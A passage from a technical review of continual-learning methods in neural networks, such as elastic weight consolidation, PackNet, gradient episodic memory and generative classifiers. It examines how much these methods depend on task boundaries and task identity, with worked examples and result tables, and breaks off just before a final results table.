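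"Memory Aware Synapses" describes its importance measure as online because each new input can update it. But in the original method, the penalty still uses weights saved at the end of the previous task, and the importances accumulate task by task. "Task-Free Continual Learning" later removed the need for an outside signal that a task has ended by looking for plateaus in the loss.

Memory aware synapses, like synaptic intelligence, keeps only one anchor. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* (2024) ranks both below the original elastic weight consolidation in how much information they retain about earlier tasks. Memory aware synapses comes last because it adds the tasks' importances together, whereas synaptic intelligence first adjusts them for how far each weight moved.

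### Learning without forgetting

A network can keep its old behaviour even if its weights change a lot. *Learning without Forgetting* (2016) therefore protects outputs, and it does so without storing old images. Before training on a new task, the method passes the new task's images through the old network and records the outputs for the old tasks. The network then learns the new labels while a second term in the loss keeps its old-task outputs close to the recorded ones.

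Suppose the old network distinguishes 0s from 1s, and the new task is to distinguish 2s from 3s. The old network might respond to a 2 by giving "0" a probability of 80% and "1" a probability of 20%. Both answers are wrong, but the split contains information about how the old network responds to curved and straight strokes. Van de Ven and Tolias preserve the whole split after softening it by dividing the output scores by 2, which turns 80% and 20% into about 67% and 33%.

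In their version, the learner saves a copy of the network when a task ends and uses it to produce these targets throughout the next task. During task N, the loss gives the new labels a weight of 1/N and the old network's outputs the rest. Without a signal that the task has changed, the learner cannot time the copy or set N.

### Variational continual learning

Instead of a single value for each weight, *Variational Continual Learning* (2017) keeps a probability distribution, usually a bell curve with a mean and a spread. Before training, the distribution is called the prior. Training on a task turns it into the posterior, which then becomes the prior for the next task. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) gives the quantity that the method maximises during task t:

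Σ E[log p(yₙ | w, xₙ)] − KL(q_t ‖ q_{t−1})

The sum runs over the task's examples and rewards weights that predict their labels. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution q_t has moved from the old one. When both are bell curves, it includes (μᵢ − mᵢ)²/(2vᵢ²) for each weight, where mᵢ and vᵢ are the old mean and spread and μᵢ is the new mean. This has the same form as the penalty in elastic weight consolidation, with 1/vᵢ² as the importance, so the penalty for moving a weight is larger when the old task determined its value more precisely.

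*The Bayesian Approach to Continual Learning* notes that the carried-over distribution changes once per task. A learner training on small batches also has to know how many examples the task contains, to keep the formula's first term, which sums over all the examples, in proportion to the divergence, which appears only once.

One version of the method also keeps a few examples from each task, called a coreset, out of the main training and uses them for a final update just before testing. It uses the resulting distribution only for prediction and does not carry it forward.

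### What goes wrong without a boundary

Zeno and colleagues consider such methods generally inapplicable when task switches are not signaled, because the methods rely on an action at each switch. Performing that action at every training step avoids the need for a signal, but it can remove the protection entirely.

The gradient of the elastic penalty is λFᵢ(wᵢ − wᵢ*). If the learner moves the anchor wᵢ* to the current weight wᵢ just before each step, this gradient is zero for any value of λ. In the two-weight example, training on B then takes the same path to (0, 0) as it did without protection.

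The same thing happens in learning without forgetting if the learner replaces its saved copy of the network before every step. The recorded outputs then equal the current ones, so matching them adds nothing to the gradient. In variational continual learning, the divergence likewise has zero gradient where the new distribution equals the old one.

Updating the prior for every batch is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a learner that processes independent batches one at a time reaches the same posterior as one that processes them together. But the learner must find the new posterior for each batch instead of taking a single gradient step away from the prior. As the posterior moves away from the prior, the divergence between them rises and limits how far the well-determined weights can move. Exact updates are infeasible for neural networks, so Zeno and colleagues proposed Bayesian gradient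 descent, which approximates them.

The opposite workaround is to never move the anchor. *Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses this version of synaptic intelligence as a baseline on a stream without boundaries. The baseline recomputes the importances after every update but keeps the anchor at the network's untrained initial weights. If the two-weight network started at (0, 0) and already had the importances of 5 and 0.05 from the synaptic intelligence example, a penalty with c = 1 would stop it at (0.5, 0.5) while it was still learning A, with a loss of 1.26.

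This version also divides by the sum of squared steps instead of the squared distance between start and finish. Under plain gradient descent, each step is −η times the gradient. If the importances use the same gradient, the ratio is roughly 1/η for every weight that has moved appreciably, so the importances barely differ between weights.

### Consolidating too late or too early

A learner could consolidate only occasionally, but how much it forgets would depend on the timing. Suppose it detects the switch to B three steps late, when the weights have already moved to (0.512, 0.512) and the loss on A is 1.20. Even with the correct importances of 10 and 0.1, the penalty pulls the weights toward values that already do poorly on A. Training ends near (0.50, −0.41), with a loss of 1.34 on A instead of 0.164.

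If A's data are no longer available, the result is worse, because the learner has to compute importances from B's data, which gives 1 for both weights. The penalty then mostly protects what the learner has already learned about B from further training on B. With the same late anchor, training ends at (0.17, 0.17), where A's loss is 3.47.

Consolidating too early protects an unfinished solution. If the learner consolidates when the weights have reached (0.5, 0.5), and training on A continues with the correct importances and λ = 1, the weights stop halfway from there to their target, at (0.75, 0.75), and A's loss stays at 0.32 instead of falling to zero. In a real network, the Fisher information may also be larger at this stage because the network's predictions are still uncertain, as in the comparison between 0.24 and 0.0099 above. The unfinished solution would then get a stronger penalty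 than the finished one.

The DeepMind researchers guarded against this when they trained agents on sequences of ten Atari games. Their system inferred the switches between games, but it added a penalty for a game only after the agent had experienced at least 20 million frames of it. Setting such a threshold requires a rough idea of how long learning takes. It is also hard to apply when tasks change gradually, because the network may be forgetting the old task before it has learned much of the new one.

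### Consolidating at every step in practice

In *Task Agnostic Continual Learning Using Online Variational Bayes with Fixed-Point Updates*, Zeno, Golan and colleagues (2020) tested the every-step workaround with online elastic weight consolidation and memory aware synapses. They trained a small network on ten Permuted MNIST tasks without announcing the switches. The table shows average accuracy over all ten tasks at a learning rate of 0.001, the best rate for both methods.

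| Penalty strength | Online elastic weight consolidation | Memory aware synapses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 40.48% | 82.63% |
| 0.1 | 52.13% | 84.56% |
| 10 | 85.06% | 72.59% |
| 150 | 54.19% | 50.64% |
| 250 | 46.20% | 46.41% |

If the anchor had always matched the current weights, penalty strength would have made no difference apart from random variation. The differences are far too large to be random, so the penalty must have been active. Zeno and colleagues describe the change as taking "the core action at every iteration", but this description doesn't specify exactly where the anchor was when the learner computed the gradient.

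A lag of one step would give some protection. The penalty's gradient would be λFᵢ times the weight's last move, so the penalty would resist repeating that move. Under a steady gradient g, each move settles at −ηg/(1 + ηλFᵢ), which is smaller for more important weights. In the two-weight example, with λ = 0.5 and a step size of 0.1, training on B would end at about (0.20, −0.20). A's loss would be 3.29, better than 5.05 without protection but far worse than 0.164 with a fixed anchor. If ηλFᵢ exceeds 1, the lag can also make a weight swing back and forth in ever larger moves. That could be one reason accuracy falls at high penalty strengths, although ordinary resistance to new learning would have the same effect.

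Consolidating at every step also makes old importances in the running sum decay with each step instead of each task. With γ = 0.9 and one update per task, a task from ten tasks ago keeps 35% of its original importance. With one update per step, the importance from 100 steps ago falls below 0.01% of its original value. If γ = 1, nothing decays, but the importances keep growing as long as training continues.

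How much the every-step penalty helped depends on which unprotected optimiser it is compared with. Without any protection, the best accuracy was 76.94% with plain gradient descent, 52.64% with Adam and 82.42% with Adagrad. The penalised runs probably used Adam. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the weakest elastic penalty scored 55.17%, close to Adam's 52.64% and well below plain gradient descent's 71.17%. If these runs did use Adam, the best penalty added about 32 points to Adam's unprotected accuracy. It beat unprotected Adagrad by less than three points.

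Adagrad's strong result makes sense given the one-step lag. Adagrad shrinks each weight's step size as that weight's squared gradients accumulate, and this running total resembles the Fisher information. Weights that mattered earlier therefore move less, without needing an anchor to old weights or a task boundary.

Zeno and colleagues also tested a stream in which the tasks changed gradually. The best penalty strength was 0.1 for online elastic weight consolidation and 0.001 for memory aware synapses, each a hundred times lower than on the abrupt stream. The gradual experiment also used a wider network, and its best learning rate was ten times higher, so the kind of transition may not explain the whole difference. The researchers tuned these settings on all ten tasks in both experiments.

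## The task index in methods that give each task its own parts

Some methods reserve parts of the network for each task instead of limiting how much shared weights can change. The learner uses the task's number to select the right parts, both in training and at test time. De Lange and colleagues note that these methods typically need a "task oracle" to activate the right parts for each prediction. In training, the learner can get the number by counting the boundaries between tasks, but this doesn't work at test time, when an image may come from any task.

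### Separate output heads

In a multi-headed network, all tasks share the layers below the heads. During training, the task number selects the head used to compute the loss, so the other heads receive no gradient. At test time, the task number selects the head that gives the answer.

Training on a new task leaves the old heads intact but changes the shared layers that feed them. *Supermasks in Superposition* (Wortsman, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) divided CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks of five classes and trained a multi-headed network on them in turn. The network scored 24.5%, where guessing would score 20%.

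Freezing the shared layers after the first task stops forgetting but makes later tasks harder to learn. In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2017) started from a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Training only a new head to distinguish 196 kinds of car gave an error of 56.4%, while training the whole network on cars gave 14.0%.

### Adding a column for each task

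Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, add a whole network, called a column, for each task. When the task changes, the method freezes the existing columns and creates a new one with random weights. Layer i of column k computes

hᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾ = f(Wᵢ⁽ᵏ⁾hᵢ₋₁⁽ᵏ⁾ + Σ Uᵢ⁽ᵏ'ʲ⁾hᵢ₋₁⁽ʲ⁾), summed over all earlier columns j

Here h is a layer's output, W holds the column's own weights, U holds the lateral connections from earlier columns, and f is a fixed nonlinear function. Training changes only the newest column's W and U. No connections run from new columns back to old ones, so every old column's output stays the same. At test time, the task number selects the column to use.

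The network grows quickly as tasks are added because each new column connects to all earlier ones. Ten tasks make 45 pairs of connected columns, and twenty make 190. *LLM-Guided Compositional Continual Learning for Robot Manipulation with Gated Low-Rank Experts* (2026) reduces each lateral connection from d² weights to 2rd, where d is the width of a layer and r is a much smaller number. With d = 256 and r = 8, each connection has 4,096 weights instead of 65,536.

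Old columns can also make a new task harder to learn. In tests on Atari games, Rusu and colleagues found that columns from earlier games improved learning on eight of twelve new games and harmed it on two. The harm was worst when the new column relied entirely on the old columns' visual features.

### Dividing up a network of fixed size

Masse, Grant and Freedman introduced **context-dependent gating**, which switches on a different subset of units for each task. *Neuromodulation-inspired gated associative memory networks* (2025) describes these subsets as sparse and only partly separate. In the version that van de Ven and colleagues tested, the learner picks the units at random for each task and reuses them at test time. A weight between two hidden units receives a gradient only if both units are on.

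Random subsets overlap, so gating reduces forgetting but doesn't rule it out. Suppose each task uses 40% of the units, as in the Permuted MNIST experiment where gating reached 90.6%. Each task then has a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of using any given weight between hidden layers. After nine more tasks, only about 0.84⁹ = 21% of the first task's weights between hidden layers remain untouched. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* reports that gating does poorly alone but beats other approaches when combined with synaptic intelligence, and this overlap may be why.

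**PackNet** prevents such overwriting by freezing weights. For each new task, it does the following:

1. It trains all the free weights on the task, while the frozen weights of earlier tasks also contribute to the output.
2. In each layer, it sets the smallest 50% or 75% of the newly trained weights to zero and briefly retrains the rest.
3. It freezes the retrained weights and leaves the zeroed ones free for the next task.

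The method records which task first used each weight. To run task 2, it keeps the weights of tasks 1 and 2, sets the others to zero and uses task 2's head. This restores the network exactly as it was when training on task 2 ended.

An old task therefore loses accuracy only once, when the method prunes its weights. Pruning half the network raised the error on ImageNet from 28.4% to 29.3%, and the error stayed there while Mallya and Lazebnik added three more tasks. The error rose to 39.2% with Learning without Forgetting.

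Later tasks have fewer free weights to use. Of about 134 million weights, 67 million were free after ImageNet, 50 million after the second task and 37 million after the third. The error on cars rose from 16.0% when cars came right after ImageNet to 18.3% with one task in between and 19.9% with two.

**Hard attention to the task** (Serrà, Surís and colleagues, 2018, *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting with Hard Attention to the Task*) learns which units each task should use. Every unit has a trainable number v for each task, and the network multiplies the unit's output by the gate 1/(1 + exp(−sv)). Training raises s during each pass through the data, so the gates begin half open, where gradient descent can adjust them, and end almost fully open or shut. For example, as s rises from 1 to 400, the gate goes from 0.62 to practically 1 if v = 0.5, and from 0.38 to practically 0 if v = −0.5. At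 test time, the task number selects the gates and the head.

After each task, the method records the largest gate value, m, that each unit has had so far. During later tasks, it multiplies the gradient of the weight between units i and j by

1 − min(mᵢ, mⱼ)

The weight between units i and j freezes if earlier tasks used both units. If no earlier task used one of them, the weight had no effect on those tasks and can safely change. The rule is stricter than necessary, because if task 1 used only unit i and task 2 used only unit j, the weight freezes even though neither task relied on it.

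Serrà and colleagues compared methods on eight image datasets, using a scale where 0 matches the accuracy of joint training and −1 matches guessing. Hard attention scored −0.06, progressive networks −0.11 and elastic weight consolidation −0.25. Since progressive networks cannot forget, their shortfall must come from learning the tasks less well than joint training does.

Eight tasks may be too few to expose the method's main weakness. In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) ran it on 50 Permuted MNIST tasks, and it had almost no free weights left by around the eighth. In a 20-task version, accuracy on old tasks fell by only 0.1 percentage points, but accuracy on new tasks was 30.5 points below that of separately trained networks. Their variant allows very small changes to frozen weights, especially those that few tasks use. It lost 14.7 points on old tasks, but its average accuracy was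 79.9%, compared with 67.6% for the original method.

Parts of a network can still change when gradients are blocked. Wang and colleagues found that hard attention lost 45.6 points on old tasks on Split CIFAR-100 with a larger network, ResNet-18. One possible cause is batch normalisation, a standard component of such networks that keeps running averages of unit activity. These averages change without gradients, so the masks would not protect them. PackNet freezes the averages after the first round of pruning.

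### Masks over weights that never change

Wortsman and colleagues leave the network's weights at their random starting values and train only a mask for each task. The mask, called a supermask, keeps some connections and removes the rest. A large network contains so many possible subnetworks that some perform well even with random weights. The output for task i is

f(x, W ⊙ Mᵢ)

where W holds the random weights and ⊙ multiplies each one by its 0 or 1 in the mask Mᵢ. The task number determines which mask to train and which to apply at test time. Forgetting is impossible as long as the learner keeps the old masks. A new mask can start from the average of the old ones, so that earlier learning helps with later tasks.

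The masks take up little space, and a single random seed can regenerate the weights. On 100 ten-class tasks made from ImageNet, supermasks reached 89.6% accuracy with 195 MB of storage and 86.4% with 66 MB. Separate networks reached 92.6% but needed about 10,200 MB. The method from Wortsman and colleagues can also choose a mask from the input alone. *A Multi-Head Model for Continual Learning via Out-of-Distribution Replay* (2022) also uses hard-attention masks without a task number at test time.

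### Gradient episodic memory

Gradient episodic memory uses the task index to file stored examples rather than to reserve parts of the network. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato keep a separate memory for each task. At every step, the method computes the gradient g of the current task's loss and a gradient gₖ on the memory of each earlier task k. It requires

g · gₖ ≥ 0 for every earlier task k

If any of these products is negative, the method replaces g with the closest vector that satisfies all the conditions. With a single earlier task whose gradient is a, this means subtracting the part of g that opposes a:

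g̃ = g − [(g · a)/(a · a)] a

In the two-weight example, training on A ends at (1, 1), where a is zero. The condition holds for any g, so the first step on B goes to (0.8, 0.8) as it did without protection. At that point:

- A's gradient is a = (−2, −0.02), and B's is g = (1.6, 1.6).
- Their inner product is −3.2 − 0.032 = −3.232, so the planned step would raise A's loss.
- Since a · a = 4.0004, the projected gradient is (1.6, 1.6) + 0.808 × (−2, −0.02) ≈ (−0.016, 1.584).

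With a step size of 0.1, the weights move to about (0.802, 0.642) instead of (0.64, 0.64). A's loss rises from 0.202 to 0.203, whereas the unprotected step would have raised it to 0.654. B's loss still falls from 1.28 to 1.04, compared with 0.82 after the unprotected step. If training continued from (0.8, 0.8) in very small steps, A's loss would stay at 0.202 until the weights solved B perfectly near (0.95, −0.95).

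The method could reach that solution only because the first step had already raised the loss on the memory. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's original condition is that the loss on each memory must not exceed its value when the previous task ended. Under that condition, the network could not learn B at all, because the value here is zero and only (1, 1) achieves it. Comparing gradients at the current weights prevents further increases in the loss but does not require the network to reverse earlier ones.

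The network can still forget, because the condition covers only the stored examples and holds only approximately for steps of ordinary size. The method also allows old tasks to improve. On 20 tasks of handwritten digits rotated by different angles, accuracy on earlier tasks rose by an average of five points after the network first learned them. That network had shared outputs and needed no task number at test time. For CIFAR-100, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used a separate head for each task, so the network needed the task number.

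The computation per step grows with the number of tasks, so during the twentieth task, every step needs 19 extra gradients. The conditions also leave fewer and fewer directions in which the weights can move. *Sequential Learning in the Dense Associative Memory* warns that this could lead to very poor learning of new tasks.

Averaged gradient episodic memory replaces all these conditions with one. It computes a single reference gradient on a random sample of stored examples from all earlier tasks (*Improved Schemes for Episodic Memory-based Lifelong Learning*, 2019). If g opposes this gradient, the method applies the projection formula above with the reference gradient in place of a. The method has to distinguish old examples from current ones but not one old task from another, so boundary signals are enough during training.

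A single condition can allow a step that harms one task. Suppose g = (1, 1), and two earlier tasks, P and Q, have gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is (1, 0), which does not oppose g, so the averaged method takes the step and Q's loss rises. The original method would change g to (0, 1), which affects neither task. According to *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019), the original better protects the worst-affected task, but the averaged version has better average accuracy because the original can block useful steps.

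### Does a known task make the problem trivial?

A learner that always has the task index can train a separate network for each task and never forget anything. Van de Ven and colleagues conclude that merely preventing forgetting should not count as the challenge in task-incremental learning. According to De Lange and colleagues, Farquhar and Gal argued that tests with separate heads hide the true difficulty of continual learning. De Lange and colleagues agreed, but used such tests so they could compare existing methods without major changes.

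The harder goal is to do better than separate networks of the same total size, which is possible only if learning one task helps with another. Van de Ven and colleagues measured this on Split CIFAR-100, with the task given at test time. Sequential fine-tuning with separate heads reached 61.4%, separate networks 76.8% and joint training 78.8%. Of the eight other methods they tested, only two beat separate networks: learning without forgetting, at 78.6%, and a replay method that generates its own examples, at 79.1%. Elastic weight consolidation reached 76.3%, well above fine-tuning but slightly below separate networks.

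Sharing matters more when there are many tasks and the network is small. In Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiment with rotated digits, each of the 20 tasks had 1,000 examples. Splitting the hidden units equally among the tasks left each separate network with only five per layer. These networks averaged 56% accuracy, against 86% for gradient episodic memory. These tasks suit sharing unusually well because they all contain the same ten digits.

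With enough storage, separate networks are hard to outperform. Mallya and Lazebnik's four separate networks took up 2,173 MB. PackNet took up 595 MB, but its errors on the three added tasks were 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than theirs.

### The cues each method needs

The table assumes that tasks arrive in blocks. Where it lists task identity as needed in training, a signal at each task boundary is enough if no task returns. "Heads only" means the method needs task identity at test time only if each task has its own head.

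| Method | Cue in training | Cue at test time | What fails without the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | Identity | Identity | Choosing which outputs to train and read |
| Progressive networks | Identity | Identity | Freezing and adding columns; choosing one at test time |
| Context-dependent gating | Identity | Identity | Switching on the task's units |
| PackNet | Identity | Identity | Pruning and freezing on time; restoring the task's weights |
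| Hard attention to the task | Identity | Identity | Updating the record of used units; selecting gates |
| Supermasks | Identity | Identity | Choosing which mask to train and apply |
| Gradient episodic memory | Identity | Heads only | Filing examples by task and forming one condition for each |
| Averaged gradient episodic memory | Boundary | Heads only | Separating old examples from current ones |
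| Elastic weight consolidation | Boundary | Heads only | Computing importances and saving the anchor |
| Synaptic intelligence | Boundary | Heads only | Turning running totals into importances; moving the anchor |
| Memory aware synapses | Boundary | Heads only | Saving the anchor and adding up importances |
| Learning without forgetting | Boundary | Heads only | Saving the copy that supplies target outputs |
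| Variational continual learning | Boundary | Heads only | Turning the posterior into the next prior |

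## What accuracy is lost when task identity is withheld at test time

The methods marked "heads only" in the table above can run without task identity at test time if all tasks share one output layer, but their accuracy may be poor. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias measured it in 2022 by testing the same methods in the task-incremental, domain-incremental and class-incremental settings.

### The 2022 comparison

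The experiments used Split MNIST with five tasks and Split CIFAR-100 with ten. Each run divided the classes among the tasks at random, and the results are averages over 20 runs for MNIST and ten for CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-100, every network started with image-processing layers pretrained on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with different classes, and then frozen. Each task had its own head in the task-incremental setting, and all tasks shared one output layer in the other two settings.

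Some methods had extra resources. Experience replay could store 100 images per class for reuse, which is a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training set but less than 2% of MNIST's. Methods that learned to model the images themselves, such as the generative classifier described below, used up to three times as many parameters as the others.

These are the final accuracies on Split CIFAR-100, where a dash marks a combination they did not test:

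| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 61.43% | 18.42% | 7.71% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 76.34% | 21.65% | 8.24% |
| Learning without forgetting | 78.59% | 29.45% | 25.57% |
| Experience replay | 76.43% | 39.00% | 37.57% |
| Separate networks | 76.83% | – | – |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 46.83% |
| Joint training | 78.78% | 46.85% | 49.78% |

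And on Split MNIST:

| Method | Task-incremental | Domain-incremental | Class-incremental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 84.32% | 60.13% | 19.89% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 99.06% | 63.03% | 20.64% |
| Learning without forgetting | 99.60% | 71.18% | 21.89% |
| Experience replay | 98.98% | 93.75% | 88.79% |
| Separate networks | 99.57% | – | – |
| Generative classifier | – | – | 93.82% |
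| Joint training | 99.67% | 98.59% | 98.17% |

Every method had task identity during training, even in the class-incremental setting, so the tables show only the accuracy lost by withholding it at test time. Training with task identity is still common. For example, *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) withholds task identifiers in its class-incremental tests but requires them during training to compute the loss.

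The scores of about 20% on Split MNIST are consistent with a network that recognises only the last two digits, and the same pattern would explain the 7.71% on Split CIFAR-100. A network that classified 77% of images from the last ten classes correctly and all other images incorrectly would score 7.7%, and 77% is about what a network trained on a single task achieves.

### A harder question or a failing method

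Accuracy can drop for two reasons when the task is unknown. The question itself is harder, because on Split CIFAR-100 the network has to choose among 100 classes instead of ten. Joint training has no earlier tasks to forget, and it still loses 29 points. If a method loses more than that, it has also fallen further behind joint training:

| Method | Total drop, in points | Drop in joint training | Further loss relative to joint training |
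|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | 68.1 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Learning without forgetting | 53.0 | 29.0 | 24.0 |
| Experience replay | 38.9 | 29.0 | 9.9 |

This division of the drop in accuracy is rough, since a method can't lose more accuracy than it has. On Split MNIST, joint training loses 1.5 points and elastic weight consolidation loses 78.4, so nearly all of the latter's drop comes from the method.

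Van de Ven and Tolias had found an even clearer case in 2019, using ten Permuted MNIST tasks and averaging over 20 runs. In the class-incremental version, the network had to name both the digit and the permutation, which gave it 100 possible answers. Joint training scored 97.68% with task identity and 97.59% without it, while elastic weight consolidation fell from 94.74% to 25.04%. Yet elastic weight consolidation scored 94.31% in the domain-incremental version, where the network also lacked task identity but only had to name the digit. Its penalty could evidently preserve all ten tasks in one shared output layer, but it failed when the network also had to tell the tasks apart.

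The domain-incremental results on Split CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret. Each of the ten shared outputs stands for one class from every task, so the same output might mean "apple" in one task and "bus" in another. Even joint training was less accurate at choosing among these ten outputs than at naming all 100 classes. Elastic weight consolidation scored 25 points lower than joint training. The network did not have to distinguish between tasks in this setting, so interference in the shared layers and outputs is the more likely cause.

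### Classes the network never sees together

Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias offer a hypothesis about why protective methods fail in the class-incremental setting. It can be set out as an argument:

1. To name a class without task identity, a model must compare classes from different tasks.
2. In the usual class-incremental stream, those classes never appear together in training.
3. Protecting old weights or outputs preserves what the network learned within each task but never makes the missing comparison.
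4. Protection alone is therefore not enough.

A network may learn to distinguish 0 from 1 and later 2 from 3, and remember both perfectly, without ever learning to distinguish 1 from 2. Without task labels, most of the pairs of classes it must distinguish come from different tasks. Only five of the 45 pairs of digits in Split MNIST belong to the same task, and only 450 of the 4,950 pairs of classes in Split CIFAR-100.

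The network may not even learn the features it would need to distinguish its current classes from later ones. *Task-Agnostic Guided Feature Expansion for Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) points out that a network can separate rabbits from whales using only the colours of the animal and the background. Training then doesn't require it to learn about ears or fins, which might matter when later tasks add other animals.

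Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, illustrate the argument with four points. Each class has a pair of weights, and its score is the inner product of those weights with the input. The first task gives class 0 the weights (−1, 0) and class 1 the weights (1, 0). These stay fixed while the second task gives class 2 the weights (1, 2) and class 3 the weights (−1, 3). The scores are:

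| Input | Correct class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

When task identity is given, the model compares only the two scores from the right task and gets all four answers correct. Without task identity, it gets all four wrong even though the old weights have not changed, because the highest score always belongs to a class from the other task.

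Weights of (0, −2) for class 2 and (−1, −1) for class 3 would classify all four points correctly while the old weights stay fixed. But during the second task the learner has no old points, so it can't check what scores the new weights would give them. Lesort and colleagues prove that protection cannot guarantee correct answers across tasks, which is a weaker claim than that it must fail.

They also trained networks on three collections of ten classes each: digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Protecting weights helped considerably with separate heads, but with one shared output layer it did little better than no protection. Replay with 100 stored images per class worked well in both versions. They had tuned the penalty strengths for separate heads and reused them for the shared layer, which may have made the contrast somewhat larger.

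In *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, Khademi Nori and Kim (2024) call the problem task confusion and distinguish it from forgetting, since a network cannot forget a distinction it never learned. They prove that a network trained to separate classes can be suboptimal even if it forgets nothing. However, the proof assumes that the best weights within the tasks differ from the best weights for all classes together, which is already most of the conclusion.

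Their hypothesis about accuracy, which is easier to test, is that with T tasks, sequential fine-tuning and protective methods can score at most 100/T percent, or 10% for ten tasks. Their own experiments are consistent with this limit, but other results exceed it. Learning without forgetting scored 25.57% on ten tasks in the 2022 comparison, and even sequential fine-tuning reached 17.26% on the ten permuted tasks in 2019. Khademi Nori and Kim mention a few earlier results above the limit but don't explain them.

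### Can protection supply the comparison?

The result for Learning without Forgetting also counts against the third premise, because the method stores no old images, yet its accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 was more than three times that of fine-tuning.

One likely reason is that its penalty applies to the new task's images. Ordinary training on these images pushes down the old classes' scores, and the penalty counteracts this. The learner therefore gets some information from each new image about how the scores of old and new classes should relate, even though it no longer trains on old images.

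In this partial comparison, the method scored 24 points below joint training, but the result depends on the data and the settings. On Split MNIST, the method scored only two points above fine-tuning. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias note that giving the penalty less weight than in an earlier version substantially improved the result on Split CIFAR-100. In Khademi Nori and Kim's experiments, a similar method scored only 9.79% on Split CIFAR-100.

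Elastic weight consolidation better fits the premise that methods against forgetting depend on task identity, with 8.24% accuracy against 7.71% for fine-tuning. But *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) shows that methods that protect weights can do better. On three versions of CIFAR-100 with an unusually large first task, the original method averaged between 20% and 33%, and the revised one between 53% and 64%, without storing any examples.

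Those figures are not comparable with the ones in the tables above because they average the accuracy after every stage, including early stages with fewer classes to choose from. A large first task also lets the network compare many classes directly. A first task with half of the 100 classes contains about a quarter of all pairs of classes, whereas ten equal tasks together contain 9%. But the revised method also became competitive with other methods when the tasks were equal in size, so the large first task is not the whole explanation.

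### Separate networks forget nothing and still need the task

Using a separate network for each task is the clearest test of whether protection against forgetting is enough, because these networks cannot forget. The 2022 comparison divided one network's parameters among the separate networks. For Split CIFAR-100, each small network had 400 units per hidden layer instead of 2,000, and all ten shared the same frozen image-processing layers.

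With task identity, separate networks scored 76.83%, more than most of the continual-learning methods. On Split MNIST, only two methods beat separate networks, both by less than 0.05 points.

Without task identity, the ten networks produce ten predictions, and there is no rule for choosing among them. Picking a network at random would give an accuracy of about 7.7%, a tenth of 76.83%. Although the ten networks forget nothing, this accuracy is no better than that of sequential fine-tuning, which forgets all but the last task and scored 7.71% in the class-incremental setting.

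Choosing the most confident network is an improvement, but it can still select the wrong one, because each network's probabilities add up to 100% over its own classes, whatever image it receives. A network trained only on 0s and 1s might label a 7 as "1" with 99% confidence, while the network trained on 6s and 7s labels it correctly with only 95% confidence.

### Making the comparison at test time

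The generative classifier avoids this problem by changing what each model learns. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a class given the image, p(y|x). Van de Ven, Li and Tolias (2021), in *Class-Incremental Learning with Generative Classifiers*, instead train a separate model of the images in each class, p(x|y). Classification then takes three steps:

1. Estimate how probable the image is under each class's model.
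2. Multiply each estimate by how common the class is, p(y).
3. Choose the class with the highest product.

By Bayes' rule, p(y|x) is proportional to p(x|y)p(y). All the classes in the experiments were about equally common, so multiplying by p(y) made no difference.

The models can be trained separately because their outputs are on the same scale. Each one estimates the probability of the same image, so a low value can indicate that the image doesn't belong to that model's class. During training, the class label serves as the task identity by selecting which model to train. The order of the classes doesn't matter, and the method doesn't require task boundaries.

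On Split CIFAR-100, the generative classifier scored 46.83% in the 2022 comparison, only three points below joint training and nine above experience replay, which trained on stored images. This result is consistent with the first premise, since the method does compare classes from different tasks, but it does so when classifying an image, so the classes never have to appear together in training. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias suggest that it may be necessary to use either replay, which allows the comparison during training, or a method like this one, which makes it afterwards.

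The method depends heavily on good features. In the 2021 experiments, it scored 49.55% on CIFAR-100 with pretrained layers, while joint training scored 54.08%. On CIFAR-10 without pretrained layers, it scored 56.03%, while joint training scored 82.07%.

Classifying an image this way also takes a lot of computation. Each class's model is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs it. To estimate one probability, van de Ven, Li and Tolias averaged over 10,000 random samples of those numbers, or a million samples per image for 100 classes. Using a single sample per class took much less computation and still gave 45.02% accuracy on CIFAR-100.

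The same models were much less useful as a source of training data, because training a classifier on all the classes together helps only if the examples represent those classes well. An ordinary classifier trained on images or features generated by the models reached only 33.84% on CIFAR-100 and 13.71% on CIFAR-10.

*Your VAR Model is Secretly an Efficient and Explainable Generative Classifier* (2025) applies the idea to newer image generators. It reports promising class-incremental results without stored data, though only on ten classes of ImageNet.

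### How much the missing comparison explains

In *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021) tested how much accuracy depends on comparing classes from different tasks. They trained two versions of a replay method on Split CIFAR-100, with a buffer of stored images from earlier tasks. One version learned features by comparing all the classes seen so far, while the other compared only classes from the same task. They then froze the features in both versions and adjusted the output layer on stored images of all classes. The second version therefore learned its features without comparing classes across tasks, but still compared them in its final decision.

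After ten tasks, the accuracies were:

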